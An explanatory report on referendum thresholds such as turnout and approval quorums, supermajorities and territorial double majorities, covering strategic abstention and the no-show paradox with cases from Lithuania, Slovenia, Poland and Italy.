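# Turnout Quorums, Supermajorities and the Quorum Paradox in Referendums

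## The kinds of threshold and what each one counts

A referendum is a vote in which the electorate decides directly on a particular law, treaty, constitutional amendment or policy. In the simplest kind, the side with more votes wins. Many countries also set a threshold, which may require a minimum turnout, a minimum number of votes on one side, a winning share well above one half, or a win in a set number of regions. A proposal can therefore win a majority of the votes cast and still fail. In May 2024, 74.5% of those who voted in a Lithuanian referendum backed an amendment to allow dual citizenship. The amendment failed because the Yes votes came to only 43.4% of registered voters (everyone entitled to vote) and Lithuanian law required 50% (Egger and Magni-Berton, 2026, *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026*).

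### Calling a referendum, and what happens if it fails

Some referendums happen automatically. In Australia, Denmark and Ireland, for example, a constitutional amendment must go to the voters. According to *Direct Democracy* (Bulmer 2017), a guide for people who draft constitutions, about half of countries have some kind of mandatory referendum. Otherwise somebody has to ask for the vote, usually the government or a parliamentary majority. Moldova's parliament did so in 2024 on the goal of joining the European Union. In Denmark one third of parliament's members can demand a referendum on a matter the majority has already decided, and in Iceland the president can call one. Citizens can often force a vote by collecting signatures. Switzerland requires 50,000 within 100 days to challenge a new federal law, and Slovenia requires 40,000. When citizens propose their own text, many countries call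 this a citizens' initiative, but the thresholds work in the same way.

A referendum's result may be binding or advisory. The Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) recommends that member states make clear in law which applies. Slovenia has recently held both kinds of referendum on assisted dying. In an advisory vote in June 2024, 54.9% of voters favoured legalising it. Parliament was free to ignore that result, but it passed a law in July 2025, and opponents then forced a binding referendum on that law.

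That second Slovenian vote was a popular veto, in which a law stands unless voters reject or repeal it. A citizens' group handed in 46,000 signatures, and on 23 November 2025, 53.4% of voters rejected the law, so it did not take effect. In a ratification vote, a proposal takes effect only if voters approve it. Ireland held two on 8 March 2024. One amendment would have extended constitutional protection to families not based on marriage, and the other would have replaced a passage on women's role in the home. Most parties supported both, but 67.7% of voters rejected the first and 73.9% rejected the second, so the constitution did not change.

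If nobody had voted, Ireland's constitution would have stayed as it was, but Slovenia's assisted dying act would have become law. The default is what takes effect when a vote does not meet its conditions. It is distinct from the status quo, which is the law or policy that applies before the vote. The two were the same in Ireland, but in Slovenia the status quo was a legal order without assisted dying and the default was the new act. They can also be the same in a popular veto. Italy's referendums on repealing laws concern laws already in force, so a failed vote leaves those laws in place. Bulmer calls votes of the Italian type abrogative and votes on laws that have yet to come into force rejective.

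### The thresholds and their formulas

Let E be the number of registered voters, Y the votes for a proposal, N the votes against it and B the blank ballots. The remaining E − Y − N − B people do not vote. "Votes cast" means Y + N. Statutes differ on whether a threshold must be reached or exceeded, which matters only when the count equals the threshold.

Under a simple majority, the proposal passes if Y > N. This is the only requirement for Swiss federal laws that citizens challenge by referendum. An act creating a state-issued electronic identity passed this way in September 2025 with 50.4% of the vote.

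A supermajority rule raises the required share of votes cast to a share s above one half, so a proposal passes if Y ≥ s(Y + N), or equivalently Y/N ≥ s/(1 − s). A 60% rule therefore requires at least three Yes votes for every two No votes, and a two-thirds rule requires at least two for every one. Florida requires 60% for constitutional amendments, and an amendment on abortion rights failed there in 2024 with 57%. The Marshall Islands requires two thirds. Of the seven amendments on its ballot in April 2025, six passed and one fell short at 64%, on a turnout of around 10%. A supermajority rule depends only on how the votes divide, so it sets no minimum turnout.

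A participation quorum, often called a turnout quorum, requires a minimum turnout, t. With Y Yes votes, N No votes, B blank ballots and E eligible voters, a proposal passes if Y > N and (Y + N + B)/E ≥ t. Italy sets t at one half for votes on repealing laws, and all five questions put to voters in June 2025 failed because only about 30% took part. Moldova sets it at one third, and its 2024 vote on European integration met the quorum and passed with 50.35%. Because a No vote counts towards the quorum just as a Yes vote does, an opponent may do better to stay at home, which is called strategic abstention.

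An approval quorum requires a minimum number of Yes votes, set as a share a of registered voters, in addition to a majority (Y > N and Y ≥ aE). Denmark requires 40% for constitutional change. Bulmer lists the Danish rule among "turnout quotas", a common label, but turnout alone does not determine whether a proposal has met it. With a turnout of 70% and 55% of votes in favour, Yes votes would make up 38.5% of registered voters and the amendment would fail. *Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) proves two relations that follow directly from the formulas. At the same percentage, an approval quorum is stricter than a participation quorum, since everyone who votes Yes has also taken part. Once the approval quorum reaches one half, the majority condition becomes redundant, because Y must exceed N if more than half of all registered voters vote Yes. Lithuania's rule for the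 dual citizenship amendment, which requires Yes votes from an absolute majority of the electorate, is of this kind.

A rejection quorum is used in the popular veto. The law falls only if N > Y and N ≥ rE. Slovenia sets r at one fifth. Article 90 of its constitution, reproduced in International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid*, requires a majority of valid votes against the law and votes against it from at least one fifth of all qualified voters. The Government of Slovenia's *Referendum, popular initiative and the European Citizens’ Initiative* describes the same test. In November 2025 turnout was 40.9% and 53.4% voted No, so No votes came to roughly 22% of an electorate that Euronews (2025) put at 1.7 million. Slovenia sets no minimum turnout for such a vote, although Egger and Magni-Berton describe that turnout as barely above the minimum needed. At a 53.4% No share,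 a turnout of about 37.5% would have been enough, and if every voter had voted No, 20% would have been enough. In September 2017, opponents of a law on a second railway track needed about 342,000 votes. According to ANSA's *Slovenia* (2017), a news agency dispatch, fewer than 300,000 people voted, so the law would have survived even if all of them had opposed it.

Laruelle and Valenciano use "rejection quorum" differently from this report, to mean a ceiling on the No votes that a proposal may attract. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) treats a quorum as an obstacle to overturning the status quo. That is accurate for Ireland-style ratification votes and for Italy, but not for Slovenia in 2025, where the side defending the status quo had to reach a minimum.

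A territorial double majority requires Y > N in the country as a whole and in at least m of its regions. For constitutional amendments, Australia requires a majority in at least four of its six states, and Switzerland requires one in a majority of its cantons. The Swiss initiative for a thirteenth monthly pension payment met both conditions in March 2024, with nearly 58% of the national vote.

| Threshold | Where it applies | A recent vote |
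|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Switzerland, challenged federal laws | 2025: 50.4% Yes, passed |
| Supermajority | Florida, 60%; Marshall Islands, two thirds | 2024: 57% Yes, failed; 2025: 64% Yes, failed |
| Participation quorum | Italy, 50%; Moldova, one third | 2025: about 30% turnout, failed; 2024: quorum met, passed |
| Approval quorum | Lithuania, 50%; Denmark, 40% (both for constitutional change) | Lithuania 2024: 43.4% of registered voters, failed |
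| Rejection quorum | Slovenia, 20% | 2025: No votes above 20%, law rejected |
| Territorial double majority | Switzerland and Australia, constitutional change | Switzerland 2024: nearly 58% and most cantons, passed |

The recent votes in the table come from Egger and Magni-Berton. Herrera and Mattozzi give a longer list of quorums as they stood in 2010, with fourteen jurisdictions at a participation quorum of 50%, among them Poland, Portugal and Taiwan. Their list also includes quorums with a base other than E. Massachusetts, Mississippi and Nebraska measured their approval quorums against the number of people who voted in the general election. Under such a rule, people who vote for governor but skip the ballot question raise the number of Yes votes needed, unlike people who stay home.

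### Blank ballots

The Council of Europe code requires that voters be able to answer yes, no or with a blank vote. In the formulas above, a blank ballot counts only towards turnout, so it helps to meet a participation quorum but has no effect on a simple majority, a supermajority, an approval quorum or a rejection quorum. Slovenia's constitution achieves this result by defining the majority in terms of "valid votes".

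Laruelle and Valenciano collect several other conventions from parliaments, where a member who attends and abstains corresponds to a voter who casts a blank ballot. Finland's parliament requires a majority of everyone present, Y > (Y + N + B)/2, so abstaining has the same effect as voting No. Until 1890 the United States Congress counted only yes and no votes toward its quorum, so members who sat in the chamber and abstained did not help to reach it. A threshold of "a majority of those voting" is therefore incomplete unless the law also states how blank votes (B) are counted.

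### One result under six rules

Suppose a country with 1,000,000 registered voters holds a ratification vote, with 280,000 votes for the proposal, 170,000 against and no blank ballots. Turnout is 45%. The yes votes make up 62.2% of the votes cast and equal 28% of registered voters.

| Rule | What the proposal needs | What it has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than 170,000 Yes votes | 280,000 | Passes |
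| 60% supermajority | 270,000 Yes votes | 280,000 | Passes |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 300,000 Yes votes | 280,000 | Fails |
| 50% participation quorum | 500,000 voters | 450,000 | Fails |
| 25% approval quorum | 250,000 Yes votes | 280,000 | Passes |
| 40% approval quorum | 400,000 Yes votes | 280,000 | Fails |

Blank ballots can change some of these outcomes. If another 60,000 people had turned in blank ballots, turnout would have been 51% and the proposal would have met the participation quorum. Its share of votes cast would still be 62.2%, but its share of all ballots would be 54.9%, which would fail a 60% rule that includes blanks in the base.

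National totals alone cannot show whether a proposal has met a territorial double majority. Suppose the country has six regions with 75,000 votes in each. Three regions vote 80% Yes, with a combined 180,000 Yes votes to 45,000 No. The other three vote about 44% Yes, with a combined 100,000 to 125,000. The national totals are the same as in the example, but the proposal has carried only three of the six regions, one fewer than a rule like Australia's requires.

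The rejection quorum is missing from the table because it applies only to a popular veto. If the same 280,000 people had voted against a law and 170,000 had voted to keep it, the No votes would be 28% of registered voters, above Slovenia's 20% quorum, and the law would be rejected.

The 550,000 people who stayed at home affect the results for the participation, approval and rejection quorums, whose formulas include E, but not those for the simple majority, the supermajority or the territorial double majority. Suppose the register had held 600,000 names instead of 1,000,000, with the same votes. Turnout would be 75% and Yes votes would be 46.7% of registered voters, so the proposal would now meet the 50% participation quorum and the 40% approval quorum. It would still be 20,000 votes short of two thirds, because the supermajority does not depend on how many people stay at home.

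## Participation quorums and strategic abstention

Suppose that 60,000 opponents of the proposal, out of the 550,000 people who stayed at home in that example, vote No instead. The proposal then has 280,000 Yes votes against 230,000 No votes, and turnout rises from 45% to 51%. That meets the 50% participation quorum, and the Yes side still has a majority, so the proposal passes, whereas it would have failed if they had stayed at home.

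| Yes votes | No votes | Turnout | 50% quorum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280,000 | 170,000 | 45% | Missed | Fails |
| 280,000 | 230,000 | 51% | Met | Passes |
| 280,000 | 290,000 | 57% | Met | Fails |

With 280,000 Yes votes, the proposal fails if there are fewer than 220,000 No votes, passes if there are between 220,000 and 279,999, and fails if there are 280,000 or more. In the notation of the previous section, and leaving blank ballots aside, it passes if tE − Y ≤ N < Y. The proposal cannot pass if Y is half the quorum (here 250,000 votes) or less, because the No votes needed to complete the quorum would also be enough to defeat it. If the Yes votes alone meet the quorum (500,000), opponents can win only by outvoting supporters. If Y is between those two values, opponents too few to outvote supporters can still defeat the proposal by not voting.

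### The no-show paradox

Voting theorists call it a no-show paradox when a voter gets a better result by staying at home than by voting for what she wants. Pauly (2013), in *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness*, credits the idea to Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams, who described it in 1983, and gives an example with five voters and a quorum of three. Two people vote Yes, two stay at home, and the fifth opposes the proposal. If she votes No, the quorum is met and the proposal passes by two to one. If she stays at home, only two people have voted and it fails.

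In this example a missed quorum has the same effect as a defeat, so a supporter has no reason to stay away. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that a Yes vote can never harm the person who casts it under any rule of this general type. An opponent has no such guarantee, because whether she does better by voting No or abstaining depends on what others do. Supporters can face the paradox too if a missed quorum leads to a third outcome. In Pauly's example, the Dutch local referendum, the city council votes on the matter if too few citizens take part. A supporter who expects to lose may prefer to leave the decision to the council, which could still adopt the proposal.

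The Council of Europe's Code of Good Practice on Referendums illustrates the problem with an electorate in which 48% favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to abstain. If everyone with a view votes, turnout is 53% and more than nine in ten voters choose Yes. Under a 50% quorum, however, the opponents can defeat the proposal by staying at home, because turnout is then only 48%. The code recommends against participation quorums and adds that opponents who stay out of the campaign are likely to increase abstention among everyone else, since a one-sided campaign attracts less attention.

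The opponents in both examples are in the minority, and they need to know this to abstain strategically. In *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008) reach the same condition with a model of individual choice, in which the people a participation quorum induces to abstain are opponents of a change who expect to be outnumbered. Opponents who expect their side to win have the usual reason to vote.

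### One opponent's choice

So far the opponents have acted as a block, but a single opponent cannot decide for 60,000 others, and her vote matters only when the count is one vote away from a different result. Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, analyse her decision. In their model every citizen supports the proposal, opposes it or is indifferent, and indifferent citizens stay at home. Voting costs nothing and no party campaigns. Citizens know what share of the population belongs to each group, but not how many people will be able to vote on the day. That number varies at random around a known average, following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. Without this uncertainty, a single vote could hardly ever change the result, so almost any behaviour would be as good as any other and the model would predict very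 little.

Supporters always vote. For an opponent, let T be the number of votes that meets the quorum, and let Y and N be the votes that everyone else casts. Her No vote changes the result in two events:

- N = Y − 1 and Y + N ≥ T. Turnout already meets the quorum and the Yes side is one vote ahead. Her vote produces a tie, and the status quo stays.
- N < Y − 1 and Y + N = T − 1. Turnout is one vote short of the quorum and the Yes side leads by at least two. Her vote completes the quorum, and the proposal passes.

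She should vote if the near-tie is the more probable event, and stay at home if the missing quorum vote is.

If all the other opponents stay at home, then N = 0, and the near-tie would require a single Yes vote to meet the quorum, which cannot happen unless the electorate is tiny. The other event, in which the Yes votes alone come to T − 1, always has some probability, so she should stay at home too. This holds for any number of opponents, so it is always an equilibrium for all of them to abstain, meaning that none of them would do better by voting while the rest stay away.

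If the other opponents vote, whether one more should join them depends on whether the expected result is closer to a turnout one vote short of the quorum or to a near-tie. Consider a village version of the running example, with an average of 1,000 people able to vote, of whom 280 support the proposal and 230 oppose it, and a quorum of 500 votes. Expected turnout is 510, only 10 votes above the quorum, while the Yes side's expected lead is 50 votes. Chance typically moves both turnout and the lead by about 23 votes (the square root of 510). A turnout just short of the quorum is therefore unsurprising, whereas a near-tie requires a shift about twice the usual size. The probability that turnout is one vote short of the quorum is about 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for a near-tie. An opponent's No vote is therefore about fifteen times as likely to pass the proposal as to stop it, even though everyone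 expects turnout to exceed the quorum.

Maniquet and Morelli present this ordering in their introduction as if it held generally, but their proof makes it conditional. If the village had 400 supporters and 380 opponents, expected turnout would be 280 votes above the quorum and the lead would be only 20. An opponent who expected the others to vote should then vote too. For large electorates in which supporters outnumber opponents but cannot meet the quorum alone, they derive an exact test. Let y and n be the shares of the electorate that support and oppose the proposal. It is an equilibrium for all opponents to vote only if

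2√(yn) > t(1 + ln((y + n)/t)).

With 28% in favour, 23% against and a 50% quorum, the left side of the test is 0.5075 and the right side is 0.5099, so the test fails and abstaining is the only equilibrium. Under a 50% quorum, the dividing line is very close to n = 0.25, or half the quorum. Outnumbered opponents who make up less than that share of the electorate do better to stay at home, whatever they expect each other to do.

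When the minority is larger, there are two equilibria with different results. Suppose 40% of the electorate is in favour and 38% against. If the opponents all vote, they lose narrowly. If they all stay at home, turnout is only 40%, which is below the quorum, and the proposal fails. The opponents would prefer the second result, but each has reason to abstain only if she expects the others to do so. A party leader who calls for a boycott can create that expectation. The model doesn't include leaders, although Maniquet and Morelli remark that leaders who want to block a referendum often deliberately lower participation.

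Opponents who abstain can also lose a referendum they would have won by voting. Suppose the quorum is one third, as in Moldova, and 35% of the electorate support a proposal while 40% oppose it. If each opponent expects the others to stay away, her vote could matter only by completing the quorum, so she stays away too. Turnout is then 35%, which meets the quorum, and the proposal passes. This can happen only with a quorum below 50%, because both groups must be larger than the quorum. Maniquet and Morelli consider it less plausible when the Yes side is far above the quorum, and very plausible when it is only slightly above, since opponents might then reasonably hope to keep turnout below it.

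How far these results apply to a national vote depends on the kind of uncertainty. In an electorate of a million, chance variation in who is able to vote would shift turnout by only about 700 votes. Voters are likely to be far more uncertain about how many people are on each side. Maniquet and Morelli extend the model by letting the sizes of the two groups be unknown. An opponent then compares the most likely outcome in which turnout exactly meets the quorum and Yes leads with the most likely exact tie. If the first is more probable, opponents again abstain in the only equilibrium. Otherwise, there are two equilibria. A cost of voting makes abstaining more attractive and can also produce an equilibrium in which supporters stay home too.

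In a further extension, some citizens do not know whether the proposal would benefit them. In one example the quorum is 20%, and 15% of the population are committed supporters. Another 9% would be better off with the status quo, but only a third of these know it. If the uninformed 6% all voted No, turnout would be 21% and the Yes side would lead by 15 to 6. The informed 3% would then do better to stay at home and leave the uninformed to vote, because their own votes would be more likely to secure the quorum than to overturn that lead.

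### Relying on the people who would not vote anyway

When opponents of a proposal stay at home, they are counted together with people who are ill, busy or without an opinion. In a country where 60% of registered voters usually vote, a proposal subject to a 50% quorum needs the support of five sixths of those usual voters if its opponents stay away, and the opponents don't have to persuade anyone. Herrera and Mattozzi describe this as an asymmetry between the two campaigns, because the side defending the status quo can rely on apathetic citizens instead of paying to bring out its own supporters. A later section covers how turnout changes when parties plan on this basis, and the Italian campaigns that have openly urged voters to stay at home.

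Oregon provides some evidence of how often additional No votes would have let a measure pass. From 1997 the state applied a 50% participation quorum to local ballot measures on property tax. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count by Foley (2006), in which 141 of 1,117 measures failed because of the quorum, four fifths of them with turnout above 40%. Half of the 141 would have passed if just enough additional people had voted to meet the quorum, even if all of them had voted No. These roughly 70 measures had Yes votes from more than a quarter of registered voters, and their opponents did better because those additional people stayed home instead of voting No. The count does not show why people stayed away. Some may have done so deliberately, but ordinary low turnout in local elections would produce the same figures.

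### Secrecy and the Polish referendum of 2023

When opponents stay at home, most people who vote are supporters, so anyone who sees them at the polls can guess how they vote. Herrera and Mattozzi mention two referendums in Weimar Germany, in 1926 and 1929, in which 93.3% and 94.5% of voters voted Yes. Both failed because the constitution also required a majority of eligible voters, so opponents lost nothing by staying away. Although the ballot was secret, an employer who saw a worker enter the polling station in 1926 could infer a Yes vote and be right more than nine times in ten.

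Staying at home is less revealing, because people do it for many reasons. In October 2023 Poland held a national referendum on the same day as its parliamentary election, so people could not boycott the referendum by staying at home without also missing the election. Under Article 125(3) of the constitution, the result would bind only if more than half of registered voters took part. The Law and Justice government asked four questions, about selling state assets to foreign buyers, raising the retirement age, removing the barrier on the border with Belarus and admitting migrants under a European Union scheme. Critics objected that the wording invited a No to each. Several opposition leaders, including Donald Tusk, called for a boycott. Many people interviewed by observers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, said the referendum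 was a means of mobilising the ruling party's voters.

Turnout was 40.91% in the referendum and above 70% in the election, and between 94.6% and 96.8% of valid referendum answers were No. At least 8.5 million people therefore voted in the election without casting a referendum ballot, and the result would have been binding if about 2.7 million of them had cast one. Those who boycotted the referendum appear to have preferred a non-binding result to a binding one of either kind. This is closer to Pauly's case of three outcomes, in which an invalid referendum is distinct from a defeat. The simple model, in which opponents of a reform abstain to keep the status quo, does not fit the boycott because No was the answer that kept existing policy on the retirement age and the border barrier.

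A shared polling day makes a boycott harder in one respect. Indifferent people who come to vote in the election may take every ballot that officials offer them, so a boycotting party can no longer rely on apathy. Its own supporters also have to be there, and in Poland they had to decline the referendum ballot in front of officials. A blank ballot would still have added to turnout, because officials counted the ballot papers in the box. The 40.91% turnout includes between 799,000 and 843,000 blank or invalid answers on each question. In a report published by EPDE (2024), a network of election-monitoring groups, Polish citizen observers concluded that refusing the paper was in practice the only way not to take part, and that it forced voters to reveal their will to officials and other voters present.

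Refusing the referendum ballot also left a written record. The National Electoral Commission issued guidelines on 25 September that were binding on local polling committees, according to Urbaniak (2023), a legal opinion on ballot secrecy for the Batory Foundation. Under the guidelines, as quoted in the Supreme Court of Poland's *I NSWR 1808/23*, officials had to issue one ballot each for the Sejm (the lower house), the Senate and the referendum. If a voter declined the referendum ballot, the official had to write "bez referendum" ("without referendum") in the remarks column beside the voter's name on the voter list. FRDL's *Referendum i wybory*, a legal commentary, attributes public interest in refusals to the constitutional rule that makes the result depend on turnout.

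Poles disputed the arrangement before, during and after the vote. In August Jacek Czaputowicz, a former minister in a Law and Justice government, said on television that the notes would amount to a proscription list of the government's opponents and breach the secrecy of the ballot. The commission defended the procedure in a public reply, PKW (2023), citing the referendum act. On polling day some officials asked voters which ballots they wanted. A complainant in the Supreme Court of Poland's *I NSWR 2035/23* reported questions such as "Without the referendum, yes?", sometimes asked with a suggestive smile, and argued that they influenced voters. The commission told committees that same day that voters could refuse a ballot but officials could not ask which ones to issue, as Radio Kielce reported. After the vote, the voter lists went to municipal offices for storage. The complainant in the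 Supreme Court of Poland's *I NSWR 89/23* feared that somebody could use them to identify voters' political views and even to blackmail a citizen or a municipal employee. He did not describe an actual case of misuse, but the lists record refusals because these affect whether turnout reaches the quorum.

### What an abstention means

Polish officials knew who had refused the ballot, but in most referendums nobody can tell whether an absent voter was an opponent, had no opinion or was ill. Pauly objects to the no-show paradox partly because a legislature that wants to learn from the result cannot interpret the abstentions. He also objects that voters must estimate how many others will vote on each side, and may estimate wrongly.

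Côrte-Real and Pereira (2004), in *The voter who wasn't there*, set out formal conditions that a voting rule should satisfy and ask which rules meet them. They trace the no-show paradox to the turnout and quorum requirements in actual referendum rules. These requirements are usually justified as a way to make the result represent the whole electorate. They formalise this aim and prove that, if people may abstain, no rule can guarantee it without restrictive assumptions about what the abstainers want.

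The running example, with 280,000 Yes votes to 170,000 No, illustrates why. If all 550,000 absent voters have a view, the electorate as a whole opposes the proposal when more than 330,000 of them (60%) oppose it, and supports it when fewer do. The vote count is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the count gives the wrong answer in one of them. An assumption about the absent voters resolves this. If they are indifferent, the majority of votes cast is also the majority of everyone with a preference, so a simple majority is enough. If they all oppose the proposal, it should need Yes votes from more than half of the electorate.

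Côrte-Real and Pereira show that the main referendum systems are compatible with representation under suitable assumptions. For a 50% participation quorum, the assumption is awkward to state. With one million eligible voters, the absent voters block the proposal at 499,999 votes, as if enough of them opposed it, but have no effect at 500,000. One more No vote can therefore change how the rule treats half a million people, which is how the 60,000 opponents at the start of this section caused the proposal they opposed to pass. Other axiomatic work does not supply a better justification. Pauly discusses a 2009 proof by Nicolas Houy that derives the participation quorum from a list of formal conditions, but he finds one of the conditions unpersuasive as a principle and notes that Houy does not offer the proof as a reason to adopt the rule.

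Côrte-Real and Pereira recommend that lawmakers first decide how to interpret abstention and then derive the referendum rule from that decision, reversing the usual order.

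## Italy's referendums on repealing laws

Article 75 of Italy's constitution, which the Consiglio regionale del Piemonte reproduces in full, lets 500,000 voters or five regional councils call a referendum on repealing all or part of a law, or of a decree with the force of law. Repeal passes if a majority of eligible voters take part and a majority of the valid votes favour it. If turnout is too low, the law survives, whatever the people who stayed at home think of it. The ballot asks whether voters want to repeal the law, so a Yes vote is a vote against it.

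Voters cannot repeal tax or budget laws, amnesties and pardons, or laws that authorise the ratification of treaties. They also cannot repeal constitutional laws, as Giornale di Brescia's *Referendum costituzionale e abrogativo* explains. The Constitutional Court decides whether each request is admissible.

Blank and spoiled ballots count towards the quorum. In June 1995, only 49.8% of registered voters cast a valid vote on a question about a form of compulsory residence, but blank and spoiled ballots brought turnout to 57%, so the repeal passed.

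### What the drafters wanted

*Quorum e referendum abrogativo* (Poggi, 2025) traces how the Constituent Assembly, which wrote Italy's constitution after the Second World War, came to adopt a quorum for referendums. The first draft, which Costantino Mortati presented in January 1947, had no quorum and required only a majority of valid votes. Members of his subcommittee worried that a tiny minority could strike down laws that parliament had passed by a large majority, so they voted, against his advice, for a participation quorum of two fifths. In later debates the Communists, led by Palmiro Togliatti, warned that a single mass party could use referendums to undo parliament's work. Tomaso Perassi then proposed the amendment that raised the quorum to one half. Poggi suggests that Perassi may have wanted to make referendums less disruptive.

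The Assembly was writing for an electorate that voted at very high rates. Turnout was 92% at the 1948 general election and stayed at 90% or more until 1983. At 92% turnout, opponents of repeal can keep turnout below a 50% quorum by staying at home only if they make up about 46% of the usual voters, and a group of that size could nearly win by voting. At the 64% turnout of the 2022 general election, abstentions by about 22% of the usual voters would be enough.

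### Turnout from 1974 to 2025

Parliament passed the law that put Article 75 into practice only in 1970, and the first vote took place in 1974. The figures below run to 2016 and come from *Referendum popolari*, a compilation by the Interior Ministry's Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali. Its 2016 figure appears to leave out voters abroad.

| Date | Subject | Turnout | Yes (repeal) | Result |
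|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1974 | Divorce | 87.7% | 40.7% | Law kept |
| June 1978 | Public order; party funding | 81.2% | 23.5% and 43.6% | Laws kept |
| May 1981 | Five questions, two on abortion | 79.4% | 11.6–32.0% | Laws kept |
| June 1985 | Wage indexation | 77.9% | 45.7% | Law kept |
| November 1987 | Five questions, on judges, nuclear power and other matters | 65.1% | 71.9–85.0% | All repealed |
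| June 1990 | Hunting (two questions); pesticides | 42.9–43.4% | 92.2–93.5% | No quorum |
| June 1991 | Preference votes in elections to the Chamber | 62.5% | 95.6% | Repealed |
| April 1993 | Eight questions, including Senate elections | about 77% | 55.4–90.3% | All repealed |
| June 1995 | Twelve questions, on unions, television and other matters | 57.2–58.1% | 35.6–64.7% | Five repealed, seven kept |
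| June 1997 | Seven questions | 30.0–30.3% | 65.5–85.6% | No quorum |
| April 1999 | List vote in elections to the Chamber | 49.6% | 91.5% | No quorum |
| May 2000 | Seven questions, including the list vote again | 31.9–32.5% | 33.4–82.0% | No quorum |
| June 2003 | Unlawful dismissal; power lines | 25.7% | 86.7% and 85.5% | No quorum |
| June 2005 | Assisted reproduction (four questions) | 25.6–25.7% | 77.4–88.8% | No quorum |
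| June 2009 | Electoral law (three questions) | 23.5–24.0% | 77.6–87.0% | No quorum |
| June 2011 | Water services (two questions); nuclear power; ministers' exemption from court hearings | 54.8% | 94.1–95.8% | All repealed |
| April 2016 | Duration of drilling permits | 32.2% | 86.4% | No quorum |
| June 2022 | Justice system (five questions) | 20.9% | 54.0–74.0% | No quorum |
| June 2025 | Labour law (four questions); citizenship | 29.9% | about 12 of 15 million voters | No quorum |

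From 1974 to 1985, the defenders of existing laws won all nine repeal questions by voting against repeal. In the divorce referendum, 19.1 million people voted to keep the law, more than half of all registered voters. The first successful repeals came in 1987, when turnout had fallen to 65%.

Turnout first fell short of the quorum in June 1990. On the main hunting question, 17.8 million people voted Yes and 1.5 million voted No, and turnout was about 3.1 million short. The repeal would have passed if another 3.1 million people had voted, even if all of them had voted No. In April 1999, turnout was only about 207,000 voters short on a proposal to abolish the list vote that filled a quarter of the Chamber's seats. More than 21 million people voted Yes and fewer than 2 million voted No.

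The June 2011 referendums are the only ones to have succeeded since 1995. Yes voters made up between 50.9% and 51.8% of registered voters on the four questions, so the repeals would have passed even if every opponent had stayed home.

### The 2005 vote on assisted reproduction

In June 2005 Italians voted on whether to repeal four parts of a 2004 law that restricted medically assisted reproduction. Maniquet and Morelli call this vote the clearest Italian case of strategic abstention, and they report the common view that turnout was low because the Vatican and the Catholic bishops encouraged people not to vote.

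| Provision to repeal | Yes votes | No votes | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on embryo research | 10.74 million | 1.46 million | 88.0% |
| Limits on access to treatment | 10.82 million | 1.37 million | 88.8% |
| Aims of the law, rights of those involved, limits on access | 10.66 million | 1.49 million | 87.7% |
| Ban on donated eggs and sperm | 9.39 million | 2.74 million | 77.4% |

About 12.7 million people, a quarter of registered voters, voted on each question. Many answered the questions differently, since the No vote on donated eggs and sperm was nearly double that on the others. Those who voted to keep the ban were evidently not following the boycott.

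The call to abstain may not have changed the result. Extra No votes can help a repeal pass, by completing the quorum, only if more than a quarter of registered voters vote Yes, and the largest Yes vote was 21.8%. If 12.1 million more people had voted, enough to meet the quorum, and all had voted No, the repeal would have lost by 13.5 million votes to 10.8 million. The boycott meant the bishops did not have to find those No votes. It may also have kept the Yes vote down by leaving the campaign one-sided.

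In June 2003, 25.7% of registered voters took part in a repeal vote on dismissed workers and power lines. Turnout was almost exactly the same in the next repeal vote, on embryos and fertility treatment in 2005, when the Church asked people to stay at home. The appeal may still have lowered turnout, because the 2005 questions might otherwise have drawn many more people than one about power lines. Opponents of repeal also had the same incentive to abstain in 2003.

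### Strategy, indifference and falling turnout

Uleri (2002), in *On Referendum Voting in Italy*, treated non-voting as a third choice alongside Yes and No and argued that Italian parties had learned to control referendums. The official counts give that claim some support. Before June 2025 Italians had voted on 72 repeal questions, and Poggi counts 39 that met the quorum, of which 23 ended in repeal. Seven of those 23 repeals would have failed if No voters had stayed home, because turnout would have been below one half.

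One of the seven, in 1987, concerned nuclear plants abroad, and another, in 1993, concerned drug law. The other five were the successful repeals of June 1995. On the privatisation of RAI, the public broadcaster, 13.7 million people voted Yes and 11.3 million voted No. If the No voters had stayed at home, turnout would have been 34% and the law would have survived. At the next repeal vote, in 1997, turnout was 30% and no question received more than 4.4 million No votes. This is what one would expect if opponents had learned to stay at home, although the sequence alone cannot show who had learned this.

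When turnout fell short of the quorum, Yes almost always had a large lead. CNOS-FAP, an Italian vocational training organisation, puts the average Yes vote in these referendums at 78.6% and takes the low No vote as a sign that opponents had stayed away. Ferro, in *Tre difetti e un rimedio per il quorum*, notes that Yes averaged about 75% in the repeal votes of the last decade. A complete boycott would have produced 100%, so some opponents stayed at home while others voted No.

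Ferro calculates how much support repeal needs if half of its opponents vote no and the other half stay at home. Let P be the share of the electorate that would vote if nobody abstained strategically, and y the share of these potential voters who favour repeal. Turnout is then P(1 + y)/2, so a 50% quorum requires y ≥ 1/P − 1. At P = 55%, repeal needs 82% support. At P = 75%, just over a third is enough, because the divided opponents also lose the count. Once P exceeds two thirds, repeal can pass even if most potential voters oppose it. Italy's rule therefore works like a supermajority requirement that rises as general participation falls. The even split is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one.

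Strategic abstention explains most of the individual failures less well. In 28 of the 33 questions that failed between 1990 and 2022, no more than a quarter of registered voters voted Yes, so the repeal would have failed however many opponents voted. The exceptions were the three questions of 1990, the 1999 question on the list vote and the 2016 question on drilling permits (where about 27% of registered voters voted Yes). In those five cases, a boycott could have saved a law that would otherwise have been repealed. In 1999, 207,000 people staying home would have been enough.

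The other 28 repeals would have failed with or without a boycott if the same people had voted Yes. But more people might have voted Yes without a boycott. Il Post's *Perché al referendum sulla giustizia non servirà il quorum* (2026) points out that supporters who doubt that turnout will reach the quorum may decide that their own vote is useless.

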